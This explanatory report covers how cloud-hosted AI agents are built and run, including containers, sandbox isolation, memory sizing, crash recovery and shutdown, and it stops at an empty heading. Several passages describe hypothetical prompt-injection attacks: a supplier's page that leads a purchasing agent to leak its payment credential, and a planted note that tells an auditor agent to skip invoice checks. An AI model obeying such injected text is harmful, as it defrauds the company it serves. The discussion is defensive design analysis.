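# AI agents in containers and across cloud regions: reliability, latency and the power to shut them down

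## The parts of a cloud-hosted agent

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses actions and a program carries them out through tools, such as a web browser, a database or a payment service. Companies commonly run agents in the cloud, on computers rented from firms like Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A cloud-hosted agent may use a small share of one machine, or its parts may be spread across many machines in several countries that belong to several firms. This arrangement affects how often the agent fails, how quickly it responds and who can shut it down. Using many machines does not necessarily divide control of an agent, since one company can run copies on two continents and delete all of them from a single account.

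The model takes in text (and often images) and produces text. To act, it needs a harness, the ordinary program that calls the model, executes its tool requests and returns the results. The shorthand "agent = model + harness" is recent. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, credits its spread to articles that Trivedy wrote for the software company LangChain early in 2026. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which a harness must supply four things during the task: a loop that alternates between reasoning, action and observation; an interface to tools; management of the context (the text that the model receives at each call); and controls such as limits and checks. Programmers also use the term "evaluation harness" for a program that scores a model's work after the task.

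*Harness Engineering* counts everything except the model as harness. This report gives two of those parts their own names, the sandbox and the session log, because they can run on other machines and fail separately. The sandbox is the isolated environment where the agent's code and commands run. The session log is the stored record of the agent's model calls, tool calls and results, and a harness can use it to resume an interrupted run. In Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026), the log is append-only, so the harness adds entries and never rewrites old ones.

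### One purchase from start to finish

A hypothetical company uses an agent with standard parts to buy office supplies. A model provider serves the model over the internet, and the harness runs on machines that the company rents from a different firm, the cloud provider. The agent's session log is stored in a session database. The agent also has a payment credential, a secret key that lets anyone who presents it charge the company's account. An employee has asked for twenty desk lamps at no more than $40 each, and the agent has found a supplier that sells them for $36.

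1. The harness sends the model provider a request. It contains the employee's instruction, the history of the task so far and a description of each available tool. One tool is called "place order" and has fields for supplier, item, quantity and price.
2. The model returns a tool call, which consists of the tool's name and a value for each field. Nobody has ordered anything yet.
3. The harness checks the call against the company's rules, such as the price limit.
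4. The harness passes the call to the sandbox, where a small program fills in the supplier's order form and sends it. On the way out, the order goes through a proxy, a relay outside the sandbox that attaches the payment credential.
5. The supplier charges the account and returns an order number.
6. The harness writes the call and the order number to the session log, then sends the result to the model in a new request. The model either proposes another call or reports that the task is finished.

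A crash between steps 5 and 6 would leave a paid order with no record of it, which is difficult for any recovery scheme to handle.

The division of labour in step 2 applies to agents generally. *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for developers who use its Claude models, explains that the model only emits a structured request and other code runs the operation. The harness repeats the cycle for as long as the model's responses end in a tool call, and it includes the earlier messages in each new request to the model. With this basic interface, the harness and the session log keep the purchase going from one call to the next, so the model provider could answer each call on a different machine without interrupting it.

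Some tools, however, run outside the harness's control, which matters later for stopping an agent. Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers, and a single request can set off several searches before the harness receives any response. AWS's *Tool use* describes a similar server-side mode in Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for renting out models. If the purchasing agent looks up lamp prices with a built-in search tool, the searches run on the model provider's machines, in a loop that the company's harness does not control.

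### Containers, zones, regions and control planes

A container is a group of processes (running programs) with its own view of the system and its own limits on memory and processor time. Containers on the same machine normally share its kernel, the core of the operating system, although some sandboxes use stronger isolation. Each container starts from an image, a package that holds the program and the libraries it needs. Kubernetes is a widely used open-source system that runs containers across many machines. Its documentation page *Containers* recommends treating containers as stateless and replaceable, so an engineer changes the program by building a new image and starting a new container from it.

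Agents fit poorly with the advice to treat containers as disposable. Kubernetes developers describe the typical agent as an isolated, stateful workload that runs as a single copy and is idle most of the time. A web server usually runs as many identical copies, any of which can answer the next visitor. Much of the engineering around agents aims to move their state out of the containers so that the containers can be disposable again.

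A region is a cloud provider's geographic area, and a zone is a separately powered part of it. According to *Availability Zones* from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, each AWS zone consists of one or more data centres, and the zones in a region are up to about 100 km apart. They are far enough apart that one fire or flood should not reach two of them, but close enough to keep synchronised copies of data with a delay of under ten milliseconds. AWS puts at least three zones in every region and says other providers often call a single data centre a region. AWS is comparing itself with competitors, but its claim is a fair reason to check what a given provider means by "region".

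Some services hide the zones from the customer. AWS's *Regional services* gives the example of DynamoDB, a database that Amazon spreads over several zones and offers at one regional address. AWS isolates regions from each other, however, and by default leaves it to the customer to copy resources between them.

The control plane is the set of services that create, configure and delete computing resources, and the data plane is the resources that do the work. Launching a server is a control-plane operation, while the running server belongs to the data plane. According to AWS's *Control planes and data planes*, control planes are more complicated than data planes and more likely to fail. If the service that deletes servers fails, a server can keep running and the agent on it can keep acting.

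Kubernetes has a control plane too. Among its jobs, as Kubernetes' *Cluster Architecture* describes, is to start a new copy of a program whenever fewer are running than the operator has configured. That is welcome when a machine dies and much less so when somebody is trying to switch the agent off. (In OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents*, "control plane" means the harness itself. This is a different use of the term. A harness calls the cloud's control plane when it needs a new sandbox, but it isn't part of it.)

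### Three arrangements of the purchasing agent

The company could set up its agent in many ways. Three of them cover most of what matters for reliability, latency and shutdown.

| Part | One container | Parts separated in one region | Copies in two regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Model provider's servers | Model provider's servers | Model provider's servers, which both copies call |
| Harness | In the container | On its own servers, in several zones | In both regions |
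| Sandbox | The same container | A separate container that starts on demand | On demand, in either region |
| Session log | Files on the container's disk | A regional database | A database in each region, with copying between them |
| Payment credential | In the container | In a vault outside the sandbox | Available in both regions |

Even when the rest of an agent runs in one container, the model runs elsewhere. Anthropic's hosting guide for its Agent SDK, a kit for building agents on the company's own harness, describes this arrangement. The harness, a command shell and the session files share one container, which calls Anthropic's servers over the internet. The guide suggests starting with one processor, 1 GiB of memory and 5 GiB of disk per agent. Anthropic puts the cost of a minimal container at about $0.05 an hour. One long session can use several dollars' worth of tokens, the units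 of text by which model providers bill, so saving on containers is a weak reason to put everything in one.

Simplicity is a better reason to run the whole agent in one container. The harness can edit files directly, and nobody has to design connections between separate services. Anthropic started this way with Managed Agents, its service for hosting customers' agents, and *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the problems that followed. If a container failed, the session was lost. A bug in the harness, a dropped network packet and a dead container all looked the same from outside. An engineer had to open a shell inside the container to tell them apart, and that container often held a customer's data.

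The credential was also exposed to any code the model wrote. In the purchasing example, a dishonest supplier could use an attack known as prompt injection, hiding an instruction in a product page that leads the model to print the payment credential and send it away. A company can fix this problem without separating the harness from the sandbox. The hosting guide recommends using an outside proxy to add credentials even when the two share a container.

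A further step is to separate the parts within one region. The harness moves to its own servers and calls the sandbox like any other tool, sending a name and an input and getting back a string of text. The session log moves to a regional database and the payment credential to a vault. The parts then depend less on each other: the harness receives an error if a sandbox fails and can ask for a new one, and another harness can continue from the log if the first one fails. OpenAI's *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* makes the same case for keeping the agent's state outside the sandbox. Separation also saves time, since a session that never runs code doesn't have to wait for a container to start.

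The drawback of splitting an agent across services is that more things have to work at once. In one container, the harness could always reach its session files. Now a purchase needs the database, the vault, the proxy and the network between them. Regional services with copies in several zones make each of these fairly dependable, but they all still depend on the region.

Running copies of the agent in two regions lets it continue when a whole region fails, which spreading copies over zones cannot do. The company has to build this itself, including a second session database and a way to keep it up to date. Having two copies also creates a risk of duplicated work. If the connection between the regions breaks, each copy may treat the lamp order as its own unfinished work and place it, so that the company receives forty lamps.

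However many regions the company adds, every copy of the agent calls the same model provider, runs the same harness code and charges the same payment account. Adding regions spreads the agent over more machines, but the same company still owns every copy.

### Where the agent runs

The purchasing agent's parts can run in different places, and which location matters depends on the question. The computation that picks a supplier runs at the model provider. The loop that turns that choice into an order runs on the cloud provider's machines. The sandbox does too, though it could run elsewhere. A security officer worried about company files needs to know where the sandbox is. A lawyer asking which country's law covers the purchase records needs to know where the session database is, and also where the model provider is, because the harness sends the provider the task history with every call.

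Commercial services differ in which parts they run and which they leave to the customer. With OpenAI's Agents API, announced in *Introducing the Agents API* (2026), OpenAI runs the harness and the customer chooses where the sandbox goes. The options in OpenAI's *Architecture* include a remote sandbox, a laptop and a container on the customer's own servers. An agent that only calls outside services doesn't need a sandbox. Even when the customer hosts the sandbox, OpenAI retains the session's state and, during the service's public beta, offers data residency only in the United States, so a European company could run every command in Frankfurt and still have its session log in America.

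Anthropic offers a similar split, described in its *Self-hosted sandboxes*. Anthropic places each session in a queue, and a program on the customer's machines collects it and runs the tool calls there. The inputs and outputs of those calls still travel to Anthropic because the model's next step depends on them. The customer can also rent the machines from another company. Cloudflare, a cloud and networking company, describes one such setup in *Claude Managed Agents*, where the agent's loop runs at Anthropic and its code runs at Cloudflare.

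A model and its harness often belong to different firms, mostly because few companies train leading models and a great many want agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025 and found that almost all relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini, the model families of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Only those three companies and Chinese developers ran their own proprietary models. The index leaves out tools that companies build for internal use, so it is only indirect evidence about a purchasing agent. But a company using an agent to buy office supplies is even less likely than a software firm to have trained a model.

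A company may also want to run the harness itself even when the model provider is willing to, because its files and internal systems often sit on a private network. When Anthropic still kept everything in one container, customers who wanted Claude to work inside such a network had to connect that network to Anthropic's or run the harness themselves. Running the harness also makes it easier for a company to change models. Nine of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined let users choose among model providers.

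Model providers can counter that harnesses become outdated. Anthropic had added a routine to its harness because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks too early as its context filled. The next model it tried, Claude Opus 4.5, did not do this, so the routine was no longer needed. A provider that maintains both the model and the harness can adjust one to suit the other, and with the hosted services of 2026, one company may well supply both more often than the index found. The same services let the sandbox run on the customer's infrastructure or with one of OpenAI's nine named partners, and Anthropic now lets customers host all of Managed Agents on their own infrastructure. If the purchasing company accepted an offer like OpenAI's, the model provider would run its loop, but the company could keep the machine that sends the orders.

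## Containers and dedicated resources

When the whole purchasing agent runs in one container, the container should keep other programs on the machine from starving the agent of resources and keep the agent's code from damaging those programs. Linux uses different mechanisms for these two jobs, and a setup that does one well may do the other badly. People use "dedicated" to describe reserved memory, a separate kernel or a whole machine, so the word alone doesn't make clear which kind of protection they mean.

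### How Linux makes a container

To create a container on Linux, a program such as Docker starts ordinary processes and has the kernel apply two features to them, namespaces and control groups. Linux has no single object that corresponds to a container.

A namespace determines which system resources are visible to a process. According to the Linux manual's *namespaces(7)*, it wraps a global resource so that the processes inside appear to have their own instance of it. Process numbers, the file tree and the network each have their own kind of namespace. In the purchasing agent's container, the harness might be process number 1, while the host (the machine underneath) lists it as 48,213. A command run inside the container to list every running program would show the harness and the shell, but none of the host's other programs.

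A control group determines how much of a machine's resources a process can use. *Control Group v2* (Heo, 2015) describes it as a way to organise processes into a hierarchy and distribute resources along it. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains that memory has two limits. Above the soft limit, the kernel slows the group down and tries to reclaim memory from it. At the hard limit, the kernel kills a process if it can't reclaim enough. A group that uses up its share of processor time only waits for its next turn, so a shortage of processor time slows an agent down, while a shortage of memory can crash it in the middle of an order.

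Control groups also let an administrator freeze or kill every process in a group at once. Killing a group works even while its processes are launching new ones, which is useful against an agent whose code keeps starting programs.

A limit caps how much of a resource a container can use but doesn't reserve any for it. An operator can therefore put ten containers with limits of 4 GB each on a 16 GB machine, and they will run normally until several need the memory at once. Kubernetes reserves capacity through a separate setting, the "request", which it subtracts from a machine's free capacity when it decides where to put a container. The kernel enforces the "limit". A container whose requests equal its limits for both memory and processor time belongs to the class "Guaranteed". One with neither setting is "BestEffort", and the kernel will usually kill it first when the machine runs out of memory.

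### What separates the agent from the host

Programs use system calls to have the kernel open files, send data or start other programs. Isolation types differ mainly in which kernel receives those calls.

| | Ordinary container | gVisor | Kata Containers or another microVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel that receives the agent's system calls | The host's | gVisor's own, which runs as a program on the host | A full Linux kernel inside a virtual machine |
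| What an attacker has to break to reach the host | The host's kernel | gVisor's kernel and the host's | The software that runs the virtual machine |
| Where the cost falls | Very little anywhere | System calls, files and network traffic | Memory and start-up |
| Requires hardware virtualisation | No | No | Yes |

In an ordinary container, system calls go straight to the host's kernel. An operator can filter out the dangerous ones, but the same kernel enforces the filter. The developers of gVisor, an open-source sandbox, describe such a program as "only one system call away from host compromise", though they are promoting their own alternative. The shared kernel can also cause problems without an attacker. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform on which the Chinese company DeepSeek trains and tests its agents. One agent there ran an ordinary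 file search that triggered a bug and crashed the kernel. Such a crash stops every container that shares the kernel. DeepSeek runs its containers inside virtual machines, which puts another boundary between them and the physical hardware.

gVisor places a second kernel, the Sentry, between the agent's code and the host. If a program asks for its own process number, the Sentry looks it up in its own table and the host's kernel never hears of it. Some requests do require help from the host, such as reading a file, but the Sentry then makes its own restricted call and doesn't pass the program's call through. An attacker would need a flaw in the Sentry and another in the host's kernel, and the two share no code. The drawback is that the Sentry's developers have had to rewrite Linux's functions one by one, so a program that relies on a function they haven't written won't work.

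Intercepting system calls also takes time. In a report published by gVisor (2021), the Chinese company Ant put the overhead at about 800 nanoseconds per call, against 70 for a native system call. Plain computation is not slowed, according to gVisor's *Performance Guide*, because the processor runs the program's instructions directly. For agents, the delay is mostly small compared with the wait for the model. *Caging the Agents* (2026), about agents in healthcare, gives 2–5 milliseconds for opening a connection and 500–3,000 for a model call. Sequential file reads took 20–40% longer. That might affect a coding agent that reads thousands of files, but would hardly affect the purchasing agent, which mostly fills in forms.

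A virtual machine goes further by giving the agent a complete kernel behind a boundary that the processor enforces. MicroVMs are small virtual machines that start quickly. The best known is Amazon's Firecracker, which *SideKernel* (2026) lists as the basis of AWS's Lambda and Fargate services. The sandbox companies E2B and Vercel also use microVMs. Kata Containers, an open-source project, turns each Kubernetes pod (the unit in which Kubernetes starts one or more containers) into a virtual machine, and the containers become processes inside it.

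Even gVisor's developers call virtual machines the gold standard of isolation, but they object to the overhead. Much of that overhead is memory. Microsoft warns customers to set the memory of each Kata virtual machine carefully when they deploy it. Huang and colleagues found two further kinds of waste in microVMs. The host and the guest (the system inside the virtual machine) may each keep a copy of the same file data, and memory the guest has finished with doesn't return to the host unless the guest reports it as free. DeepSeek has run at least 3,200 containers on one machine, or 800 microVMs. These are densities reached in practice, not hard limits, so they give only a rough idea of the ratio. MicroVMs also start more slowly, by a second or two in the tests in *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025), which presents a competing product.

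### Three meanings of "dedicated"

Reserving memory and processor time for an agent protects it from resource-hungry programs on the same machine, but they all still share the host's kernel. *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) describes an experiment in which one program ran for 80 minutes while the experimenters added another memory-hungry program every ten minutes, up to seven. The first program slowed down both in an ordinary container and under gVisor, because each of its requests for memory had to wait for a lock in the host's kernel that the added programs were also using. In a Firecracker microVM, it was slower at first but then held steady, because it had already obtained its memory from the host.

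Giving an agent its own kernel doesn't reserve memory for it. In *TenonAgent*, Zhang, Xuan and colleagues (2026) ran agents in Firecracker microVMs on hosts with 8 to 16 GB of shared memory and nothing to manage how the agents shared it. The microVMs protected each agent very well from the others' code but hardly at all from their memory use. Only 20–70% of attempts succeeded, because the hosts kept running out of memory.

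The "server" that a company rents from a cloud provider is normally a virtual machine, which may share its hardware with other customers' virtual machines. Providers also rent out whole physical machines that no other customer uses. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TideSand*, used one from AWS with 64 processor cores and 128 GB of memory.

A dedicated machine helps with resources that are hard to partition. Li and colleagues found no good ready-made way to divide memory bandwidth (the rate at which data moves between memory and processor) among sandboxes. At DeepSeek, tasks with strict time limits had 45.2% more delay when other work ran on the same physical cores, and 17.3% more after engineers kept unrelated work off those cores. A dedicated machine also helps protect against side-channel attacks, in which a program infers another's secrets from traces in shared hardware, such as the timing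 of memory access. According to gVisor's developers, neither gVisor nor a virtual machine prevents these attacks by itself.

These benefits last only while the machine stays uncrowded. If the company fills its private machine with its own agents in ordinary containers, the agents share one kernel and compete for the same memory. The cloud provider still owns the machine and can switch it off.

For the purchasing agent, a separate kernel is probably worth having, because the agent opens suppliers' web pages and may run code that the model wrote after reading them. Reserved memory is worth having if a crash during an order would be expensive. A private machine seems hard to justify for buying office supplies.

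### Agent Sandbox

Agent Sandbox, an open-source extension of Kubernetes that Google introduced in November 2025, lets an operator make most of these choices in one configuration file. Its central object, a "Sandbox", is a single pod with a fixed network name and storage that survives restarts. The operator can pause a Sandbox and resume it later. Google's *Unleashing autonomous AI agents* explains that the operator can also set a time at which the system deletes it. This is a sensible precaution against an agent running longer than intended.

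Agent Sandbox relies on other software for isolation, which the operator names in one field of the configuration. The choices include gVisor (*gVisor Isolation*) and a virtual machine with its own kernel (*Kata Containers Isolation*). The simplest example in Agent Sandbox's documentation omits the field, in which case Kubernetes uses the cluster's default, usually an ordinary container. An agent can therefore run in a "Sandbox" and still share the host's kernel, so a company that relies on the isolation should check which software its sandboxes use.

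Kubernetes developers estimate that starting a pod takes about a second, so Agent Sandbox can keep a pool of environments already running. The operator writes a template with the image, resource limits and security settings, and the system starts a chosen number of environments from it. When a harness needs an environment, it files a claim and receives one from the pool, and the system starts a replacement. Royal and Hockin (2026) report in *Agent Sandbox on GKE is now available for everyone* that 90% of claims on Google's hosted version of Kubernetes finish within 200 milliseconds.

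The pool speeds things up by reserving memory for tasks that nobody has submitted yet. Google keeps part of this reserve as suspended virtual machines, which cost less. Idle agents also waste resources. Royal (2025) acknowledges in *Introducing Agent Sandbox* that the isolation that makes a sandbox safe also makes it more likely to be underused. To reduce this waste, Google saves a snapshot of the idle sandbox, suspends it, and restores it when the agent has work again.

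### How much memory an agent uses

To measure how much memory and processing power an agent needs, Zheng and colleagues ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, on tasks from SWE-rebench, a collection of real software problems, and recorded its use of both every second. They ran it in containers without resource limits on a single machine with 24 processor cores and 128 GB of memory. GLM-4.7-Flash, running on a local graphics processor, attempted 111 tasks, and Claude Haiku 4.5, called over the internet, attempted 33 of the same ones. The paper's total of 144 tasks is therefore 144 runs on 111 different tasks.

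At rest, the agents used about 185 MB of memory, nearly all of it for the harness. Tool calls typically raised this to between 500 MB and 2 GB, and the heaviest reached 4 GB. The peaks lasted a second or two. With Haiku, 98.5% of the jumps above 300 MB happened during tool calls, though these took up only 28.5% of the time. Memory use depended on the command rather than the type of tool. A file-history command in Git, a version-control program, needed around 13.5 MB on average, while a software test suite could add more than 500 MB.

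The paper's most quoted figure, peak memory use 15.4 times the average, comes from a single task, the most extreme case. In that task, on a medical imaging library, memory peaked at 4,060 MB and averaged 264 MB. The lightest task peaked at 197 MB.

Model reasoning took 40–45% of each task's total time, which leaves 55–60% spent outside the model. Tools took only 13–24% of the total, and starting the container and the harness took the other 31–48%. Most of that startup time was spent by Podman, the program that ran the containers, on adjusting file ownership in images averaging 3.5 GB. A pool of pre-started environments could do this before a task arrives. Once the agents were running, tools took about 20% of the time with Haiku and 35% with GLM, so the model was still the slowest part.

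Past resource use poorly predicted future use. Three runs of the same task took 402, 222 and 259 seconds, and each produced a different solution. The number of exchanges with the model did not predict peak memory use either.

These numbers may not apply directly to other agents, because the study covers only one harness, one benchmark and one machine. Coding is also heavy work for an agent, and the purchasing agent would never run a test suite. Sampling once a second can miss shorter peaks. The figure for variation between runs comes from one task, and both models are small and have since been superseded. The general pattern holds elsewhere, though. At DeepSeek, around 90% of sandboxes used, on average, no more than 5% of the processor capacity they had requested. Li and colleagues, working with the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, found that processor use peaked at 4 to 25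 times the mean.

### The sizing problem

A company running coding agents like these on a host with 128 GB of memory can fit 32 if it reserves 4 GB for each, or 64 if it reserves 2 GB and accepts that the heaviest tasks will fail. Even with 64 agents, most of the capacity it pays for would usually sit idle, because they would use about 12 GB of memory at rest, less than a tenth of the total, and about a third of the processor capacity on average.

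It could instead set each agent's memory limit near its average use. An agent on the medical imaging task would then have 264 MB, and the kernel would kill a process as soon as the tests needed more, which could destroy the agent's unsaved work. No fixed limit works well, because an agent's memory needs change from one tool call to the next, while the limit applies to the whole container.

Alternatively, the agents can share the host's memory. At rest, 200 agents use 37 GB, leaving 91 GB, which is enough for 23 of them to reach 4 GB at once. Zheng and colleagues report that agents are at peak demand less than 2% of the time, so about four would be peaking at any moment. If the peaks were independent, 24 agents would almost never peak together.

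Agents' memory peaks often aren't independent. A company may start all its agents at nine in the morning or give them the same job on the first of the month. When Zhang and colleagues submitted identical tasks together so that the peaks coincided, many unmanaged agents ran out of memory. Agents also hold on to memory after they've finished using it. In Zheng and colleagues' worst case, repeated test runs left 502 MB unreleased. If each of the 200 agents kept an extra 300 MB, that would take up 60 of the 91 spare gigabytes.

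Sharing a host can also distort an agent's results without crashing anything. Li and colleagues tested this with AlgoTune, a benchmark in which agents try to make programs run faster. When they rescored the agents' finished programs, unchanged, on a crowded host, the scores changed by 77% on average, with very wide variation. An agent that measures its own work under these conditions could reject a good change because other workloads slowed the test.

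Several research systems try to get the benefits of sharing without these failures. AgentCgroup, which Zheng and colleagues built after their measurements, gives each tool call its own control group. The agent can declare in advance that a command will need a lot of memory. When memory runs short, the kernel slows or freezes the less important commands before it kills any. In a small test that replayed three recorded runs with too little memory for all of them, the kernel killed one run without AgentCgroup and none with it.

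AgentCgroup did worse in later comparisons. Zhang and colleagues gave a batch of scientific tasks to agents on a machine with 8 GB of memory. The batch took 43 minutes with no memory management, 293 with AgentCgroup and 8 with the team's own system, TenonAgent. They were testing a rival, but AgentCgroup's poor result has a plausible explanation, since slowing a program down doesn't free the memory it already holds. TenonAgent removes idle sandboxes once their state is safely stored, then rebuilds them when the agent has something to run.

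When the host is busy, Li and colleagues' system, TideSand, holds back the model's response until there is room to run the tool call it contains. This works because the agent can't tell a delayed response from a slow model. The call starts late but runs at normal speed, so its measurements stay accurate. In one set of tests, strict reservation never used more than a fifth of the host's memory. Across all the tests, TideSand completed 3.8 to 10 times as many tool calls per hour as strict reservation, with similar accuracy.

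Whether this is worth the effort depends on the model as well as the agent. By Anthropic's figures, a minimal container costs little compared with the tokens, but Li and colleagues found that processors and memory made up 16% of the cost of a demanding set of terminal tasks with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and 74% with the cheaper GPT-6 Luna. A company with thousands of coding agents on cheap models has a strong reason to share memory carefully. For a single purchasing agent, the 1 GiB that Anthropic suggests is a reasonable starting reservation. That is over five times what the coding agents used at rest, and the company can raise it if the agent's browser needs more.

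### Separate containers with a shared service

Suppose the company runs two agents, a buyer that places orders and an auditor that approves the suppliers' invoices. Each has reserved memory, its own kernel and its own physical machine, so both are "dedicated" in every sense. Both can also write to the same database of notes about suppliers.

A dishonest supplier uses prompt injection to get the buyer's model to write in the notes that head office has verified the supplier's prices and that its invoices need no further checks. The next morning the auditor's harness retrieves the note and sends it to the model, which may well approve an inflated invoice. Both agents have used the database as the company configured it. The supplier hasn't exploited a kernel flaw, and no code has passed between the machines.

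Neither agent can read the other's memory, use up its processor time or crash its kernel, but the two can still communicate. gVisor's developers note that an attacker who takes over a program in a gVisor sandbox still has access to everything the sandbox is allowed to reach. A shared folder, a message queue or a ticket system would serve the supplier just as well as the database. Sometimes agents are meant to communicate, and Agent Sandbox gives each sandbox a stable network name partly so that agents can find each other.

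Network rules offer only partial protection. Google's hosted Agent Sandbox supports a policy that blocks all connections except those the operator allows, and DeepSeek filters its sandboxes' traffic by address, port and protocol. But the auditor needs the database to do its job, and these filters can't distinguish a useful note from a planted instruction. The company therefore has to control how the database itself is used. It could let the buyer write notes only in a section that the auditor never reads, or have an employee review notes before they reach the auditor. Deleting the buyer's container would not be enough, because the note would still be in the database.

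## What survives when a container fails

Anything that exists only inside a container is lost when the container fails, so a restarted agent can resume only from what was stored elsewhere.

Five kinds of state matter for the purchasing agent. The conversation holds the employee's request and the progress so far. The files might include a spreadsheet of lamp prices, and the running processes might include a browser with twenty lamps in its basket. The credentials let the agent pay. There may also be an unfinished action, such as an order the agent has sent but not had a reply to. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a system can copy files and processes because they are local, while the state of an outside service belongs to its provider. Restoring the conversation to an earlier point doesn't cancel an order, and restoring files doesn't bring back the programs that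 were using them.

Whether the restarted agent is "the same agent" is partly a matter of definition. The model can't settle the question, because it keeps nothing between calls. A practical test is whether the agent can finish the task without forgetting or repeating anything important. Anthropic's hosted service also keeps parts of the agent fixed during a session. According to Anthropic's *Session operations*, an open session's tools can change, but its model and configured system prompt (the standing instructions) cannot.

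By the practical test, an agent can lose a good deal and still be the same. Zhang and colleagues' system, TenonAgent, may discard a sandbox between two actions and rebuild it later, but only under certain conditions. The conversation and the record of progress must be stored outside the sandbox, and any files that later actions need must be in designated folders. Each action must run as a fresh process that doesn't rely on programs left running by earlier ones. The last action must have ended completely, with its outcome recorded. If the agent still needs a background server it has started, TenonAgent keeps the sandbox. The browser with the full basket wouldn't meet these conditions either, though losing it would waste only a few minutes' work, which is much less serious than losing track of an order that has already gone out.

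### Anthropic's redesign of Managed Agents

In Anthropic's original version of Managed Agents, the whole session was lost if its container failed. Anthropic compares such a container to a named pet that can't be replaced, unlike interchangeable cattle. In April 2026, the company described a redesign that separated the harness, sandbox and session log so that a failed harness or sandbox could be replaced.

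The harness reports a sandbox failure to the model as a tool-call error, and if the model tries again, the harness can start a new container from a standard recipe. If the harness itself crashes, its replacement needs only the session's ID to fetch the log. The old harness wrote events to that log as they happened and kept nothing else that matters after a crash.

The log has no such substitute. Anthropic promises in its design that the log is durable, and every other recovery depends on that. Rebuilding a sandbox from its recipe restores only what the recipe contains. Anthropic saves a checkpoint of a session's container when the session goes idle, but if the container fails during a task, recent file changes would presumably still be lost.

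After a temporary error, a session enters a "rescheduling" state and the service retries automatically. This is convenient, but it can get in the way of someone trying to stop the agent. Deleting a session removes its log and sandbox but not its credential vaults or memory stores. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* says that because the service keeps this data on its servers, it doesn't currently qualify for the company's zero-retention terms or its customer agreements under HIPAA, the US health-privacy law.

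The redesign also reduced time to first token, the wait between a session accepting work and producing the first token of its response. The median wait fell by roughly 60%, and the 95th percentile (the wait that one session in twenty exceeds) fell by over 90%. The model can now start while the container is still being prepared, whereas before, every session had to set up a container and copy the code repository first.

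Anthropic produced these figures in its own testing and does not report the waits in seconds, the number of sessions or the mix of tasks. The figures also cover only the start of a session. If the purchasing agent's first action needs a sandbox, the agent may still have to wait for one a moment later, so the whole purchase could take nearly as long as before.

A company that hosts Anthropic's harness itself has to arrange this persistence. By default, Anthropic's Agent SDK keeps the session transcript on the container's disk, where it doesn't survive a restart or a move to another machine. The company can connect a store that receives copies of the transcript, but not of the agent's other files. The transcript copy can have gaps, because when the SDK can't deliver a batch of entries, it drops the batch, issues an error message and continues. If the lamp order was in a dropped batch, an agent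 that resumed from the store would have no record of the purchase.

### Snapshots, replay and starting again

Companies have three main ways to bring an agent back: restore a snapshot of its memory, replay its log, or start the task again. The table assumes that the whole agent runs in one container, except for the replay log and the payment credential, which are stored outside it.

| State | Memory snapshot | Replay of a log | Starting again |
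|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Returns as it was at the snapshot | Returns up to the last recorded event | Lost, apart from the original request |
| Files in the container | Return as they were at the snapshot | Lost unless stored elsewhere | Lost unless stored elsewhere |
| Running processes | Return, but without their outside connections | Lost | Lost |
| Payment credential | Still in the vault | Still in the vault | Still in the vault |
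| Order sent since the last save | Stands, but the agent has no record of it | Stands, but the agent has no record of it | Stands, but the agent has no record of it |

A memory snapshot copies a running container so that it can later resume from the same point. On Google's hosted Kubernetes, the snapshot includes the memory of every process, the open files and the container's own file system, according to Google Cloud's *About GKE Pod snapshots*. It leaves out persistent volumes, which are storage that exists separately from the container, and connections to the outside close on restore. The purchasing agent's browser would come back with its page open but have to reconnect to the supplier. Some snapshots don't include memory. Vercel's sandbox snapshots save only files, so a program that was halfway through its work doesn't resume.

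Systems take snapshots of an agent at convenient moments. *DeltaBox*, a research system from 2026, takes them while the agent waits for the model, which hides the delay. Inspect, the evaluation tool of the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), saves checkpoints only between turns, never during a tool call. After a crash, the agent returns to its last saved state, but any changes it has made to the outside world since then remain.

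This mismatch can let an agent reuse permissions as well as repeat work. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) restored an agent to a point just before it had used a single-use approval. A server that checked only whether the approval was genuine accepted it again in both trials, while a server that kept a list of used approvals refused it.

Planarian, the system that Guo and colleagues built, also tries to reverse changes made outside the container. Before changing a row in a remote database, it saves the old values, and it restores them on a rollback. In tests on system and database administration, managing state this way added 1–3% to completion time. However, Planarian can reverse a change only if the outside service offers some way to undo it. A supplier may let a company cancel an order, but perhaps not after it has shipped.

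Replaying a log is also known as durable execution. The system records the result of each step, and after a crash it runs the program from the beginning but skips the completed steps. AWS's *Lambda durable functions* supports runs of up to a year this way. Temporal, another durable-execution system, takes the output of a finished step from its history instead of running the step again (Tenzer and Smith, 2024, *What is idempotency?*). Pydantic, which makes software for building agents, connects its agents to Temporal so that each model request and tool call becomes a step. If the purchasing agent crashes after its fourteenth step, the replay uses the fourteen recorded results without calling the model or paying for tokens again.

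A step that was running during the crash has no recorded result, so Temporal reruns it from the beginning. *L3M* (2026) describes a harness built around a log and acknowledges the same gap between an action and the record of its result.

Replay also depends on software that doesn't always behave as its users expect. In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) tested five agent frameworks and found that no two resumed in the same way. LangGraph didn't repeat finished work after a planned pause, but did after a sudden crash. CrewAI repeated completed steps, contrary to its documentation. LlamaIndex Workflows also repeated steps, as its documentation warns. Later releases may behave differently from those Khan tested. A company could check how its own agent resumes by crashing it on purpose while it is connected to a test supplier.

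Restarting a task from the beginning needs no stored state and suits tasks that only read data, such as comparing lamp prices. It is the riskiest method for tasks that change something. Pydantic gives the example of an agent that has already issued a refund when its run fails. The retry has no record of the earlier work, so the company pays for the tokens twice and the customer gets two refunds.

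### Why a repeated model call can give a different answer

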